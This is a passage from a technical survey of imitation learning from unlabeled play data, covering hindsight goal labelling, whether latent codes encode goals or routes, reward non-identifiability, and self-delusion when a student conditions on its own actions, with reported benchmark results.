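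PLATO chooses its windows by contact, using a sensor signal to divide play into periods before, during and after the robot touches an object. It takes the goal from the end of the contact or from the period that follows, when the object may still be sliding or falling. The policy learns to reproduce the actions before and during the contact, given the same goal and latent code. If the robot reaches for a block and pushes it, the result of the push is therefore also the goal for the reach, however long the reach takes.

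The latent code also changes. The encoder that produces it takes only the contact period as input, and the network that proposes codes at test time receives only the objects' starting and desired states, not the robot's position. Belkhale and Sadigh want the code to represent an affordance, meaning a way of using an object, such as grasping or turning it.

PLATO was tested in a two-dimensional world where an agent pushes, pulls, lifts, tips and rotates blocks. The scripted data came from programs that chose among these actions at random, and the human data came from about eight hours of play by one person. The table gives success rates averaged over the seven tasks.

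| Method | Scripted play | Human play |
|---|---|---|
| Play-GCBC | 52.2% | 40.4% |
| Play-LMP | 54.8% | 45.1% |
| PLATO, with robot position in the proposal network | 58.3% | not tested |
| PLATO | 82.9% | 71.1% |

PLATO did better than the two older methods on every one of these tasks, with both kinds of data. The version in the third row kept the contact-based windows and goals but, like Play-LMP, gave the proposal network the robot's starting position. It lost most of the advantage, so better goals alone don't explain the improvement. Belkhale and Sadigh suggest that a network given the robot's position relies on it too much and fails when the robot strays from familiar positions.

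The human play was also less free than the word "play" implies. The operator saw the test tasks beforehand and tried to perform each about equally often, but was free to do other things too. Lynch and colleagues likewise assume that the operator doesn't spend all their time on one object, an assumption they call brittle.

In a simulated 3D playroom, PLATO opened and closed the drawer in every trial, while both older methods did much worse. But PLATO did no better than Play-GCBC on one of the ten playroom tasks, scoring 60.4% to Play-GCBC's 60.6%.

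PLATO does not distinguish accidental contact from intended contact. If the robot brushes a cabinet door on its way to a block and the door opens slightly, Belkhale and Sadigh count this as a valid example of opening the door slightly. They argue that the example shouldn't affect other tasks, because its start and end states differ from theirs, unless such accidents are common enough to distort how the robot approaches the block. They also inserted false contact signals, so that up to 12% of the supposed interactions involved no contact. Performance on most tasks dropped little, but success at pulling a block to the right fell from 81.4% to 10.1% at the highest level of false contact. That figure comes from a single training run, and pulling results varied without a clear pattern.

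### Any later observation as a goal

PLATO looks for better goals, whereas *From Play to Policy* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lets any later observation serve as a goal. Its method, the conditional behavior transformer (C-BeT), takes a short sequence of current observations and a sequence from later in the same recording. It learns which actions people took when they went on to reach that later point. The method doesn't need to determine which later state the person had in mind, and it can connect an action to an outcome far beyond the end of a one-second window.

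C-BeT also handles several routes without a latent plan. Before training, it sorts the recorded actions into groups with k-means clustering. The transformer then predicts a probability for each group and a correction that turns the group's typical action into a precise one. Cui and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a fork whose branches later rejoin. Only the left turn makes sense if the student is given a goal on the left branch, but both turns are reasonable if the goal lies beyond the point where the branches rejoin, so the student must be able to represent both.

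The researchers tested C-BeT on such a fork in the driving simulator CARLA and on the BlockPush and Kitchen simulations from the previous section. Scores in the first two columns go up to 1, and the Kitchen column shows how many of four requested jobs the student completed.

| Student | Driving | Block pushing | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play-GCBC | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| Play-LMP | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
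| Behavior Transformer, no goal | 0.31 | 0.34 | 1.77 |
| C-BeT, one mode only | 0.62 | 0.35 | 2.74 |
| C-BeT | 0.98 | 0.90 | 2.80 |
| C-BeT with human labels | 1.00 | 0.89 | 2.75 |

Play-LMP's scores are weak evidence of how well it works in its original use, because these tasks last much longer than the short movements it was designed for. Comparing C-BeT with the version that can represent only one mode is more informative. The choices left open once the outcome was known were important in driving and block pushing but made little difference in the kitchen. The single-mode version's low block-pushing score may not be entirely due to missing modes, since the regression student that Datres and colleagues trained did well on BlockPush when free to choose the order.

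The last row is good evidence that the goal can be read off the outcome. Cui and colleagues replaced the later observations with hand-assigned labels, and performance hardly changed. The demonstrators in these datasets probably achieved their goals most of the time, so the outcome and the label carried almost the same information. The same result would be more surprising in a dataset where the demonstrators made many mistakes.

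Volunteers recorded 4.5 hours of play on a real robot with a toy kitchen, without instructions to perform particular tasks. C-BeT then completed 24 of 50 single-task trials, compared with 12 for a student without a goal input. It opened the oven in nine of ten trials, but the student without a goal opened it in six, so completing a task doesn't always show that the student used its goal. C-BeT succeeded in only 3 of 20 trials that involved turning a stove knob. The image-processing network couldn't distinguish the knob's positions better than chance, so the student effectively couldn't read the desired position off the goal image.

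### Play data in 2025 and 2026

A complete final state can also include details that aren't part of the goal. If a person moves a cube and the recording ends with the gripper half open above it, a student could treat the gripper's position as part of the goal. Lynch and colleagues partly avoided this in their image experiments by leaving the robot's joint readings out of the goal. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) pairs each hindsight goal with a query that specifies which parts of the state have to match, so any state that matches those parts counts as a success. During training, the default method picks these parts at random or in blocks, without being told which ones describe objects. At test time, a user can ask for a cube position and leave the gripper unspecified.

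*DreamFormer* (Kotb, Weber and colleagues, 2026) also still uses latent plans. It keeps Play-LMP's recognition and proposal networks but trains the policy inside a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The goal is either the last state of a window or a written instruction. People wrote instructions for only about 1% of the data, and they did so after seeing the recordings, so even the written goals describe what happened and may not match what the operator wanted.

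Their benchmark, CALVIN, contains about 24 hours of play and measures how many of five consecutive instructions a robot can follow before it fails. When training and testing used the same environment, goal-conditioned cloning without latent plans averaged 1.11 instructions, and an older cloning method with plans averaged 1.82. DreamFormer averaged 2.52, slightly less than HULC, another cloning method with latent plans, which averaged 2.64. When Kotb and colleagues kept their world model but trained the policy by cloning, one version's average fell from 2.44 to 1.70. So much of the recent improvement comes from changing how the policy learns while keeping the same kind of hindsight goal.

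Other researchers use play mainly to learn what actions do. In *PlayWorld* (2026), general-purpose robot policies collect play without human supervision, and the recordings are used to train a world model. In *PlayPolicy*, He, Dou and colleagues (2026) clone a few minutes of human play with a policy that has no goal input, as Dinyari and colleagues did. The policy then collects hours of further play, which they use to train a world model that also receives no goal.

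The student uses a goal only when the robot has to act. In the simulated tests, the play policy proposes 1,024 action sequences, and the world model predicts the next 50 steps for each. A planner scores the predicted states by how close they come to the requested goal, and the robot carries out the first 25 steps of the best sequence before planning again. Because the student compares predicted outcomes with the goal, it needs neither the operator's intention nor a hindsight label.

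He and colleagues compared this planner with hindsight cloning on the same amount of data. On Push-T, the planner covered at least 90% of the target area in 98% of trials, compared with 74% for hindsight cloning. But cloning the play data without a goal also reached 64%, so the hindsight goals added only 10 points. In a harder simulated task, a robot hand had to rotate a cube by more than 90 degrees to a requested orientation. The planner came within 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees) in 91.4% of trials, compared with 53.9% for hindsight cloning and 36.7% for undirected play. On a real hand, the planner reached 90.0%, but the researchers did not test hindsight cloning there.

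Hindsight goals gave the student some control over the cube, but far less than planning did with the same recordings. The planner also had the advantage of comparing many possible actions before each move, while the cloned policy had to produce a good action directly. The hindsight labels could still be right, and the cloned student may have done worse because short recorded paths to nearby orientations didn't teach it how to combine many of them into a large rotation.

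## Whether the code stands for a goal or a route

A hindsight goal has a fixed meaning because it is a recorded state, but the meaning of a latent code is harder to establish. A code that separates two groups of trajectories might stand for the demonstrators' goals, routes, identities or starting points.

### Turning left and wanting the left exit

Suppose that the corridor's left exit leads to a street and the right exit to a courtyard, and that a two-valued code separates left-goers from right-goers perfectly. The first value could mean "get to the street". It could also mean "turn left at the junction", which is a policy label, because it names a way of acting and no outcome. Both readings give every recorded action the same probability, so for any set of demonstrations D from this corridor,

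P(D | street) / P(D | turn left) = 1.

A thousand more walks would therefore not change the odds between the two readings. Changing the code by hand does not help either, because it changes the turn and the exit together.

The two readings give different predictions when builders reroute the passages so that the left one leads to the courtyard and the right one to the street. If new signs show where each passage goes, a student whose code stands for the street should turn right, while one whose code is a policy label will still turn left and end up in the courtyard.

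A code can also track the person. Suppose Anna recorded 90% of the walks to the left exit and Ben recorded 90% of the walks to the right exit. A code that identifies only the walker predicts the exit correctly 90% of the time and carries 1 − H(0.1) = 0.53 bits about it. A researcher who compared the code only with the exits might mistake it for a slightly noisy code for the goal. The researcher could tell the two apart by checking whether the code differs between Anna's left walks and her right walks, as a code for the goal would. The same check works for starting points, provided that some walkers from each entrance went to each exit.

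The code that made Li and colleagues' car pass on the left or the right stands for a route, since the car ends up ahead either way. Hausman and colleagues' arm reached for different targets, which are different outcomes, but their method also gave two codes to two paths when there was only one target. Even with several targets, a code stands for a goal only if the arm still reaches for the same target after it moves. If the target stays in place, the code could just as well mean "swing to the upper left." The distinction hardly applies to Hausman and colleagues' simulated walkers, which ran forward or backward, because the way of moving is itself the outcome.

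### Many rewards for the same behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning seems to offer a way to infer the goal from the turn. It represents the objective behind the behavior as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and searches for rewards under which the behavior makes sense.

Too many reward functions make the observed policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell (2000) call degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. They propose preferring rewards that separate the observed policy as far as possible from worse ones. This rule is sensible, but it does not come from the demonstrations.

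Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly what remains undetermined about the reward when the data are unlimited. If the demonstrators always act optimally and take every optimal action some of the time, their policy shows only which actions are best in each state, so any reward with the same best actions fits equally well.

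Demonstrators who make mistakes reveal more, if the mistakes follow a known pattern. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses better actions more often, with probabilities that depend exponentially on how much better they are, so the frequencies show how much each action is worth. Two kinds of change to the reward still leave the behavior the same. The first is potential shaping, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

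to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here γ is the discount applied to each later step and Φ is any function of the state (set to zero at states where the task ends). If Φ is 0.5 at the junction and zero elsewhere, the walker receives 0.5γ for entering the junction and pays 0.5 on leaving it one step later. Once discounted, the two amounts cancel exactly, so no walk shows whether this bonus exists.

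The second kind matters more for the corridor. It allows any change that keeps the expected reward of each action in each state the same, so steps that cannot happen can have any reward. Suppose reward A gives 1 for arriving at the street, and reward B gives 1 for turning left at the junction, wherever that leads. In the original corridor a left turn always leads to the street, so A and B differ only on impossible steps, such as turning left and arriving in the courtyard. No amount of behavior recorded in that corridor can distinguish them.

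Once the builders have rerouted the passages, the impossible steps become possible, and a planner with reward A turns right while a planner with reward B turns left. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. Let τ₁ describe where actions lead in the training environment and τ₂ where they lead in the new one, and write down any value L(s, a) you like for every action. There is then a reward R₂, indistinguishable from the true one in the training environment, such that

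E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = L(s, a), with s′ drawn from τ₂,

for every state and action where τ₁ and τ₂ differ. The demonstrations therefore place no limit on what the learned reward pays for the actions whose results have changed.

The proof depends on rewards that can vary with an action and its result together. If the designer lets the reward depend only on where the walker is, that rules out reward B and removes this ambiguity. The restriction is reasonable for people leaving a building, but it would be wrong for a driver who dislikes left turns, because that driver's reward depends on the turn itself.

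Demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments can also reduce the ambiguity, according to Skalse and colleagues, who cite Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021). With mixed demonstrations, however, nobody knows which recordings share a reward. Suppose half of all walkers want the street, and that half of all walkers turn left in the original corridor and half turn left in the rebuilt one. The totals would be the same if half of all walkers simply had a habit of turning left. The drifts would be the same too, because people drift toward the side they will leave by.

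An uneven split would distinguish the two explanations. If 70% of walkers want the street, 70% turn left in the first building and 30% in the second, whereas if 70% turn left out of habit, they do so in both. This comparison works only if the same mix of people uses both buildings. A recording that follows one person through both would be better evidence, since someone who wants the street turns left once and right once.

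### Latent factors without labels

Latent-variable methods have a similar limit, even when nobody tries to recover a reward. Researchers call a representation disentangled if each of its variables tracks one underlying factor in the data, such as the goal or the walking speed. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that unlabeled data alone cannot guarantee disentanglement. They show that, for two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many transformations mix all the factors together while leaving their joint distribution unchanged. The original factors and the mixed ones can then generate exactly the same data, so no method that uses only the data can identify which set is the real one.

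For a small example, replace the two exits with a long wall of doors. Let z₁ describe the position of the door a walker wants and z₂ the walking speed, with both following independent standard bell curves. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The mixed values in u also follow independent standard normal distributions. A decoder that first reverses the mixing produces the same walks with the same probabilities, so z and u score equally on any measure of fit. But raising u₁ by 1 moves the door by 0.71 units and raises the speed by 0.71 units. A user who changed u₁ to send the student to another door would also change its speed.

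The theorem does not cover a single two-valued code like the one in the corridor, but a designer still can't control which difference that code represents. If half of the walkers heading to each exit walk fast, the code could separate left from right or fast from slow. Either separation would yield the full bit of InfoGAIL's information reward.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers could not identify the good models without labels. The datasets contained pictures of objects rather than demonstrations. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem ignores the structure of real data, which may favor the right solution. Demonstrations have such structure because people usually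 choose their actions to achieve something.

### Building the goal into the model

Inverse reinforcement learning with several intentions uses this structure by giving each value of the code its own reward function. If there are K rewards and a share ρₖ of the demonstrators follows reward Rₖ, a trajectory's actions have the probability

Σ ρₖ × Π π(aₜ | sₜ, Rₖ),

where the sum runs over the rewards, the product runs over the steps, and π is the policy that a planner computes for that reward. Training alternates between estimating which reward each demonstration served and adjusting the rewards to explain the demonstrations assigned to them. Two equally good routes to one door can then share a reward, whereas a method that groups trajectories by similarity would tend to split them. Meta-inverse reinforcement learning replaces the separate rewards with one reward function that takes a context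 variable, inferred from a demonstration, as an extra input.

*Latent Goal Allocation for Multi-Agent Goal-Conditioned Self-Supervised Imitation Learning* (Chen, Huang and Shi, 2021) gives the code its meaning more directly. In its simulation, three agents move on a plane with three landmarks, and each agent has to reach the landmark assigned to it. The recordings contain all the agents' movements and the landmarks' positions, but not the assignments. The code is the number of a landmark, and the policy uses that landmark's position to choose actions.

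Chen and colleagues train the model with variational expectation-maximization, a method that alternates between guessing hidden values and fitting the model to the guesses. In outline, each round works as follows:

1. For each agent at each moment, compare the recorded acceleration with what the current policy would do if it were heading for each landmark.
2. Give each landmark a probability in proportion to its prior probability times the probability that the policy gave to the recorded acceleration.
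3. Adjust the policy to make the recorded accelerations more likely, counting each landmark according to its probability.

Suppose the three landmarks are equally likely at first, and the recorded acceleration is three times as likely under the policy for the first landmark as for either of the others. The landmarks' probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the next adjustment mostly trains the policy to head for the first landmark. Early on, when the guesses are nearly even, each movement is paired with the right landmark about a third of the time. "Move toward the given landmark" is probably still the most consistent pattern in those pairs, so learning it would improve the policy and sharpen the next guesses.

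The starting positions and landmarks were random, so "landmark 2" was not in any consistent direction. A policy label such as "go left" would therefore have failed.

The published graph shows scores averaged over five training runs, on a scale where an untrained policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. Latent goal allocation scored well above behavioral cloning for every number of demonstrations tested. But the cloned policy received a randomly chosen landmark for each agent, which was correct only a third of the time. A stronger comparison would have labeled each agent with the landmark it finally reached, as in hindsight cloning. That label would be correct whenever the expert succeeded.

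The method also needs a list of candidate goals, and it infers only which agent was pursuing which goal. It treats each time step separately, so it doesn't require an agent to keep the same landmark from one step to the next.

### By-products and the assumption of efficient planning

A recording can show results that the demonstrator did not care about. *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) describes a cook who moves a box of crackers into a storage area and then puts a bowl on the stove. The cook may have wanted the crackers in storage, or the box may just have been in the way.

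Huang and colleagues decide between the two by asking which aim makes the movement more efficient. If C is the cost of moving an object along a path, they score each aim by

P(path | aim) ∝ exp(−[C(path taken) + C(best path still to go) − C(best path from the start)]).

The expression in square brackets is the wasted effort. Suppose the box had to move 12 cm to reach the storage area and 25 cm to clear the way for the bowl, and the cook moved it 26 cm. This wastes 14 cm if the goal was to store the box but only 1 cm if it was to clear the way, so the box was probably just an obstacle. If clearing the way had taken 10 cm and storing the box 25 cm, the same movement would suggest that the cook wanted the box in storage.

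The test used videos of 24 cooking tasks in a mock kitchen, with four demonstrations of each. A program got credit only if it named the complete goal exactly. Treating everything true in the last frame as the goal never succeeded. Treating every result along the way as part of the goal succeeded 24% of the time, and the best earlier method succeeded 26% of the time. The full method reached 47%, and a version that could not consider whether an object was in the way reached 29%. The final state is therefore a poor guide to the goal when it contains many facts and the demonstrator cared about only a few.

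The researchers then gave an inferred goal to a robot in a real kitchen. The person in the video had moved a sugar box out of the way before cooking. The robot's kitchen also had a sugar box, but it wasn't in the way, so the robot left it alone and cooked the food. A policy that copied the actions would have moved the box. This was an illustration, not a measurement of success rate. The robot's planner also already had definitions of terms such as "cooked" and "on the stove" that applied in both kitchens.

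The method assumes that people move efficiently and in a way that makes their intentions clear. A tidy cook who always pushes things well out of the way would mislead it. *GRAIL* measures how much such habits can matter. In one of its tests, simulated walkers crossed a grid to one of two corners. Each corner had several shortest routes, but the walkers always went north first for one corner and east first for the other. A recognizer that had learned its own efficient routes by reinforcement learning was given the first 20% to 40% of each walk. Its F1 score was about 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1, which is roughly chance. Recognizers cloned from the walkers' demonstrations scored 1.0.

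The reinforcement-learning recognizer, which assumes that walkers move efficiently, did somewhat better than the cloned one when walkers took the shortest path. With only 10% of each walk visible and two possible goals, it scored 0.80 and the cloned one 0.73. With four goals, the scores were 0.72 and 0.63. These gaps may not be reliable, because the results varied a lot between the ten test problems.

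Each cloned recognizer is trained on demonstrations already sorted by goal, so it is named after a goal but represents a policy. It captures a walker's habits well, but it contains no plan for reaching the corner if the usual route is closed, and the *GRAIL* experiments did not test such changes. A planner could find another route, but using one to interpret a walker's habits may lead to the wrong goal.

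### Demonstrators who make their goal clear

Demonstrators can reduce the ambiguity. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) gives the example of a green block next to a red one, with a blue block farther away. If a teacher wants the blue and green blocks close together and moves the blue one, it also ends up close to the red one, and an observer can't tell which was intended. Moving the green block to the blue one leaves the red block behind and makes the goal clear.

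In their simulation, a teacher robot shows a learner robot how to arrange three blocks in 35 different ways. The learner infers the goal g of a demonstration d from its own policy:

P(g | d) ∝ P(g) × Π π(aᵢ | sᵢ, g).

The formula multiplies evidence as the Bayesian mixture predictor does, but uses the learner's policy in place of the teacher's. An ordinary teacher trains by reinforcement learning to reach every goal. A pedagogical teacher also applies the formula to its own successful trajectories and receives an extra reward when the inferred goal is the one it was pursuing. A pragmatic learner trains on its own trajectories in the same way, while a literal learner does not.

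To measure ambiguity, the researchers chose 500 situations in which one arrangement could satisfy two goals at once, and checked whether the teacher's demonstrations of the two goals had the same result. The results matched in 64% of cases for the ordinary teacher and 9% for the pedagogical one. The next table shows how often the learner inferred the teacher's goal and how often it could reach a goal itself, with two different numbers of demonstrations per goal.

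| Teacher and learner | Inferred, 100 demos | Reached, 100 demos | Inferred, 1,000 demos | Reached, 1,000 demos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, literal | 30.9% | 50.2% | 75.3% | 93.3% |
| Pedagogical, literal | 49.6% | 62.7% | 80.0% | 94.5% |
| Ordinary, pragmatic | 61.3% | 84.8% | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69.2% | 89.4% | 84.7% | 97.1% |

With few demonstrations, training the learner helped more than training the teacher. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the pragmatic learner had almost no advantage in inferring an ordinary teacher's goals, and clearer demonstrations mattered more. This makes sense if some of the ordinary teacher's demonstrations fit two goals equally well, because no learner could tell from them which goal was intended.

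Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also added behavioral cloning to the pragmatic learner's training. With 100 demonstrations per goal, the learner reached 52.5% of goals but correctly inferred only 2.3%, about the rate expected from guessing among 35 goals. They explain that the cloning updates changed the action probabilities that the inference depends on. So a policy can reach many goals even when it can't be used to infer a demonstrator's goal.

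Their learner had help that an imitator trained on mixed, unlabeled demonstrations lacks. The teacher told it whether each guess was right, and a demonstration entered its training data only if the learner had understood it correctly. The learner also practiced by itself, which an imitator trained purely by cloning does not do.

In the corridor, clearer demonstrations would help a student that uses the record a lot. If walkers drifted toward their exit with probability 0.95 instead of 0.8, the uncertainty left at the junction would fall from 0.41 to 0.04 bits. But the student still couldn't tell from these walks whether the walker wanted the street or the left turn, because a stronger drift is evidence for both. A teacher could distinguish the two by sometimes taking a detour that starts on the right and loops around to the left exit.

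## What happens when the student acts on its own guess

A student that watches someone drift left three times has good evidence about where that person is going. When the student itself walks, it chooses the drifts without knowing anyone's goal, so they are not evidence about a goal. A student trained only on recordings will still update its belief as if they were, because every action in the recordings came from a demonstrator. Ortega and colleagues (2021) call the resulting errors self-delusions. Whether the updating does harm depends on what the hidden variable is.

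### Opening a box at random

In their prize-or-frog game, the expert knows which of the two boxes holds the prize and opens it. Let Θ be the number of the box with the prize and A the number of the box that someone opens. Both values of Θ are equally likely at first. If the model sees the expert open box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

The model then correctly assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. When the model chooses a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so the best it can do to imitate the expert is to open each box with probability ½. Suppose it opens box 1. If it updates as before, it again assigns probability 1 to the prize being there, although the real probability is ½.

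The error comes from the factors 1 and 0 in the formula, which are the probabilities that the expert would open box 1 for each location of the prize. They describe a choice that depended on Θ, and the model's choice did not. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat the model's action as an intervention, written do(A = 1), which means that something outside the recorded process set the action. Its probability q is then the same for both locations and cancels:

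P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = ½q / (½q + ½q) = ½.

The chance of finding the prize is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, as it should be.

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same difference with a lawn sprinkler. A running sprinkler is evidence about the season, because farmers use sprinklers more at some times of year. If you turn the sprinkler on yourself, you learn nothing about the season, though the pavement still gets slippery. So you can learn an action's effects by intervening, but not its usual causes.

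Once the model has looked inside the box, it can also use what it found, O. The two rules are

conditioning: P(Θ | A, O) ∝ P(Θ) × P(A | Θ) × P(O | Θ, A)

intervening: P(Θ | do(A), O) ∝ P(Θ) × P(O | Θ, A).

The two rules differ only in the factor P(A | Θ). If the model opens box 1 and finds the frog, the second rule correctly puts the prize in box 2. The first rule gives no answer, because under it the model's choice of box 1 rules out box 2, and the frog then rules out box 1.

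### Wanting the left exit or knowing that it is open

Suppose first that the walkers in the corridor differ only in which exit they prefer. The student starts by drifting left or right, with probability 0.5 each. If it drifts left and conditions on that action, its belief that the goal is the left exit rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and its chance of drifting left again from 0.5 to 0.68.

This is exactly how the demonstrators behaved, since 68% of those who first drifted left did so again. The probability of any sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of each action given the earlier ones:

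P(a₁, a₂, a₃) = P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × P(a₃ | a₁, a₂).

A student that draws every action from these conditional probabilities therefore produces each trajectory as often as the demonstrators did. Its belief about the goal has no basis at the first step, but becomes true because the student acts on it. The student picks a goal at random and then commits to it about as firmly as a demonstrator would.

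If the student instead treated its drifts as interventions, its belief would stay at 0.5, so it would drift left half of the time at every step. Only 25% of its walks would contain three drifts to the same side, compared with 52% of the demonstrators' walks. Half of its walks with three left drifts would end at the right-hand exit.

Now suppose the walkers don't care which exit they use, but one of the two is locked each day and they know which. They drift toward the open exit with probability 0.8 and always leave through it. The recordings look the same as before. After three left drifts of its own, a student that can't see the locks will still assign a 98.5% probability to the left exit being open. But its drifts don't affect which exit is open, so the real chance is still 50%. Averaged over all its walks, the student would be about 90% confident that the exit it favors is open, when that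 exit is open only half of the time.

This false confidence does no damage until the student receives real evidence. Suppose a lamp at the junction, which also appears in the recordings, points to the open exit 75% of the time. The lamp should change the odds by a factor of three. A student that has drifted left three times starts with odds of 64 to 1 on "left", so if the lamp points right, the odds are still 21 to 1 on "left". Even after two left drifts and one right, the odds are still 4 to 3 on "left" when the lamp points right. If the student always takes the exit it considers more likely to be open, it will never follow the lamp against its own drifts, and it will succeed 50% of the time. A student that treats its drifts as interventions will follow the lamp and succeed 75% of the time.

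Conditioning on one's own actions is therefore safe when the hidden variable influences only the demonstrator's choices, but it goes wrong when the variable also influences what happens after those choices. The demonstrator's preference for the left exit has no effect on what happens when the student acts, but the lock on the door does. Since the two versions of the corridor produce identical recordings, the student can't learn from the recordings which rule to use. More generally, Ortega and colleagues point out that calculating the effect of an intervention requires knowing what causes what.

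*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction and analyzes only hidden variables that affect both the expert and the environment. In its example, human drivers have heard the weather forecast and slow down when the road may be icy. A self-driving car without the forecast could take its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice.

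A goal can also be a hidden fact if the student doesn't get to choose it. If a friend is waiting at one of the exits and only the demonstrators know which, a student that commits to an exit at random will miss the friend half of the time. The same is true of a language model that has to work out what a user wants. Ortega and colleagues count a writer's intention and emotional state among the things hidden from a language model, and argue that the model should treat all its own words as interventions. That seems stricter than necessary for some of those words. If a model starts a story in a gloomy tone, it can keep to that tone without being wrong. But if it guesses who wrote a research paper, an example from later work, it may then treat the guess as if someone who knew had written it.

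### Repeating the first guess

Ortega and colleagues also describe a longer game, in which an expert plays a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model imitates the expert without a label showing which arm is best.

When a pull gives no reward, the odds that the arm is best, relative to any other arm, should fall by a factor of three. But a model that conditions on its own pull as if the expert had made it also multiplies the odds by six, because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one. The odds therefore double after a failed pull. After a reward, they rise by a factor of 18, so the model becomes more confident in the arm it chose whatever the result.

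In three sample runs of 20 pulls, the model that conditioned on its actions settled on the best arm once and on a wrong arm twice. The model that treated its actions as interventions tried more arms early and was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) call this repetition latching in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. They studied how it depends on the reliability of the expert and of the feedback, running 100 trials of 2,000 pulls for each combination. The learner that ignored its own choices when forming its belief matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The learner that counted them as evidence matched the expert for some combinations and failed for others, with a sharp boundary between them. In one failing case, it repeated its first pull indefinitely and was right one time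 in five, the same as guessing.

The boundary follows from the odds. With the expert described above, a failed pull lowers the belief in an arm only if the feedback is right more than six times in seven. This threshold is lower when the expert makes more mistakes, because each choice is then weaker evidence about the best arm. Swamy and colleagues did find that conditioning worked over a wider range of feedback when the expert was less accurate. This is odd for imitation learning, where students usually learn better from better demonstrators.

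The learners in those trials calculated their beliefs exactly. Vuorio and colleagues instead trained a recurrent network by ordinary cloning on the five-armed game, and it closely matched the exact conditioning rule, both on the expert's games and on its own. It predicted the expert almost as well as possible but still played much worse than the expert. More data or a larger network would only have brought it closer to the exact conditioning rule, which is itself a bad policy.

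Latching can also happen when there is no hidden goal or fact. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, a 2026 work on imitation and causality, discusses a car whose recordings include the dashboard brake light. The light is on whenever the driver has just been braking, so an imitator may learn to brake because the light is on. A student that keeps repeating itself therefore may not have inferred anything about what the demonstrator wanted or knew.

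### Asking the expert during training

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching to prevent self-delusion. In each episode, the designer draws the hidden fact at random and shows it only to the expert. The student predicts the expert's next action, samples an action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert then states what it would have done in the same situation, and the student's prediction is scored against that answer using log loss. The student's action stays in the record instead of the expert's answer.

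In the corridor with locked exits, suppose the student has just drifted left. The expert's next answer will be "left" with probability

½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5,

because the student's drift had nothing to do with the locks. The student therefore minimizes its loss by predicting 0.5, not 0.68. Ortega and colleagues prove that, in general, this loss is lowest when the student treats its past actions as interventions. They did not test the method on a trained network.

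Swamy and colleagues show that the method is equivalent to an older form of imitation learning with an interactive expert. They tested a related algorithm, DAgger, which repeatedly has the expert label situations that the student reaches, on two tasks. In the first, a simulated two-legged body had to run at a target speed that only the expert could see, while the student saw whether it was running too fast or too slowly. In the second, which used a four-legged body, the target speed was revealed to the student only after 200 steps. Some students received the current state and others the last five steps.

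On average, the cloned students did worse with the extra history than without it. Students trained with DAgger showed no such sharp decline, and they eventually predicted the expert's actions better when they had the history. These experiments show that a longer record can hurt a student's performance once the student produces part of it, even though, by the argument from prediction, a longer record can only help a student predict a demonstrator. The experiments cover two tasks with four training runs each, but the results agree with earlier reports of self-driving systems that repeated their last steering, braking or acceleration.

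In these tasks, the target speed works like the lock, although it looks like a goal. Someone else sets it, and the student's readings depend on it.

If the walkers in the corridor differ only in their preferences, asking them for corrections would teach the student not to commit to either exit. After the student drifts left, half of the experts want the left exit and half want the right, so their answers again average 0.5. Counterfactual teaching therefore removes the useful commitment to a goal for the same reason that it removes false beliefs about facts.

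It also requires an expert who is available during training, and recordings can't replace one. If the student drifts left where the recorded walker drifted right, the rest of the recording no longer fits. The designer could switch to another recording that begins with a left drift, but it may come from a day when the other exit was locked. Even a dataset of every possible walk would have this problem. Ortega and colleagues did not resolve how to learn the right policy from recordings alone.

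### Learning the hidden fact from its effects

Vuorio and colleagues replace the expert with practice in the environment. Their method rests on the observation that a hidden fact changes what happens after an action, so a student can learn to recognize it without looking at anyone's choices. Training alternates between four steps:

1. The student acts in the environment, without access to the hidden fact.
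2. An encoder reads the student's trajectory and produces a latent code, and a second network uses the code to predict what each action leads to. Both networks train on these predictions.
3. The encoder assigns a code to each expert demonstration.
4. The policy learns to reproduce the expert's actions, given the current state and the code.

The student's actions in the first step don't depend on the hidden fact, so nothing trains the encoder to treat the choice of action as evidence. Once trained, the student updates the code after every step and uses it to choose its next action. On the five-armed game, this student converged to the exact intervening rule, though it needed more training than cloning did.

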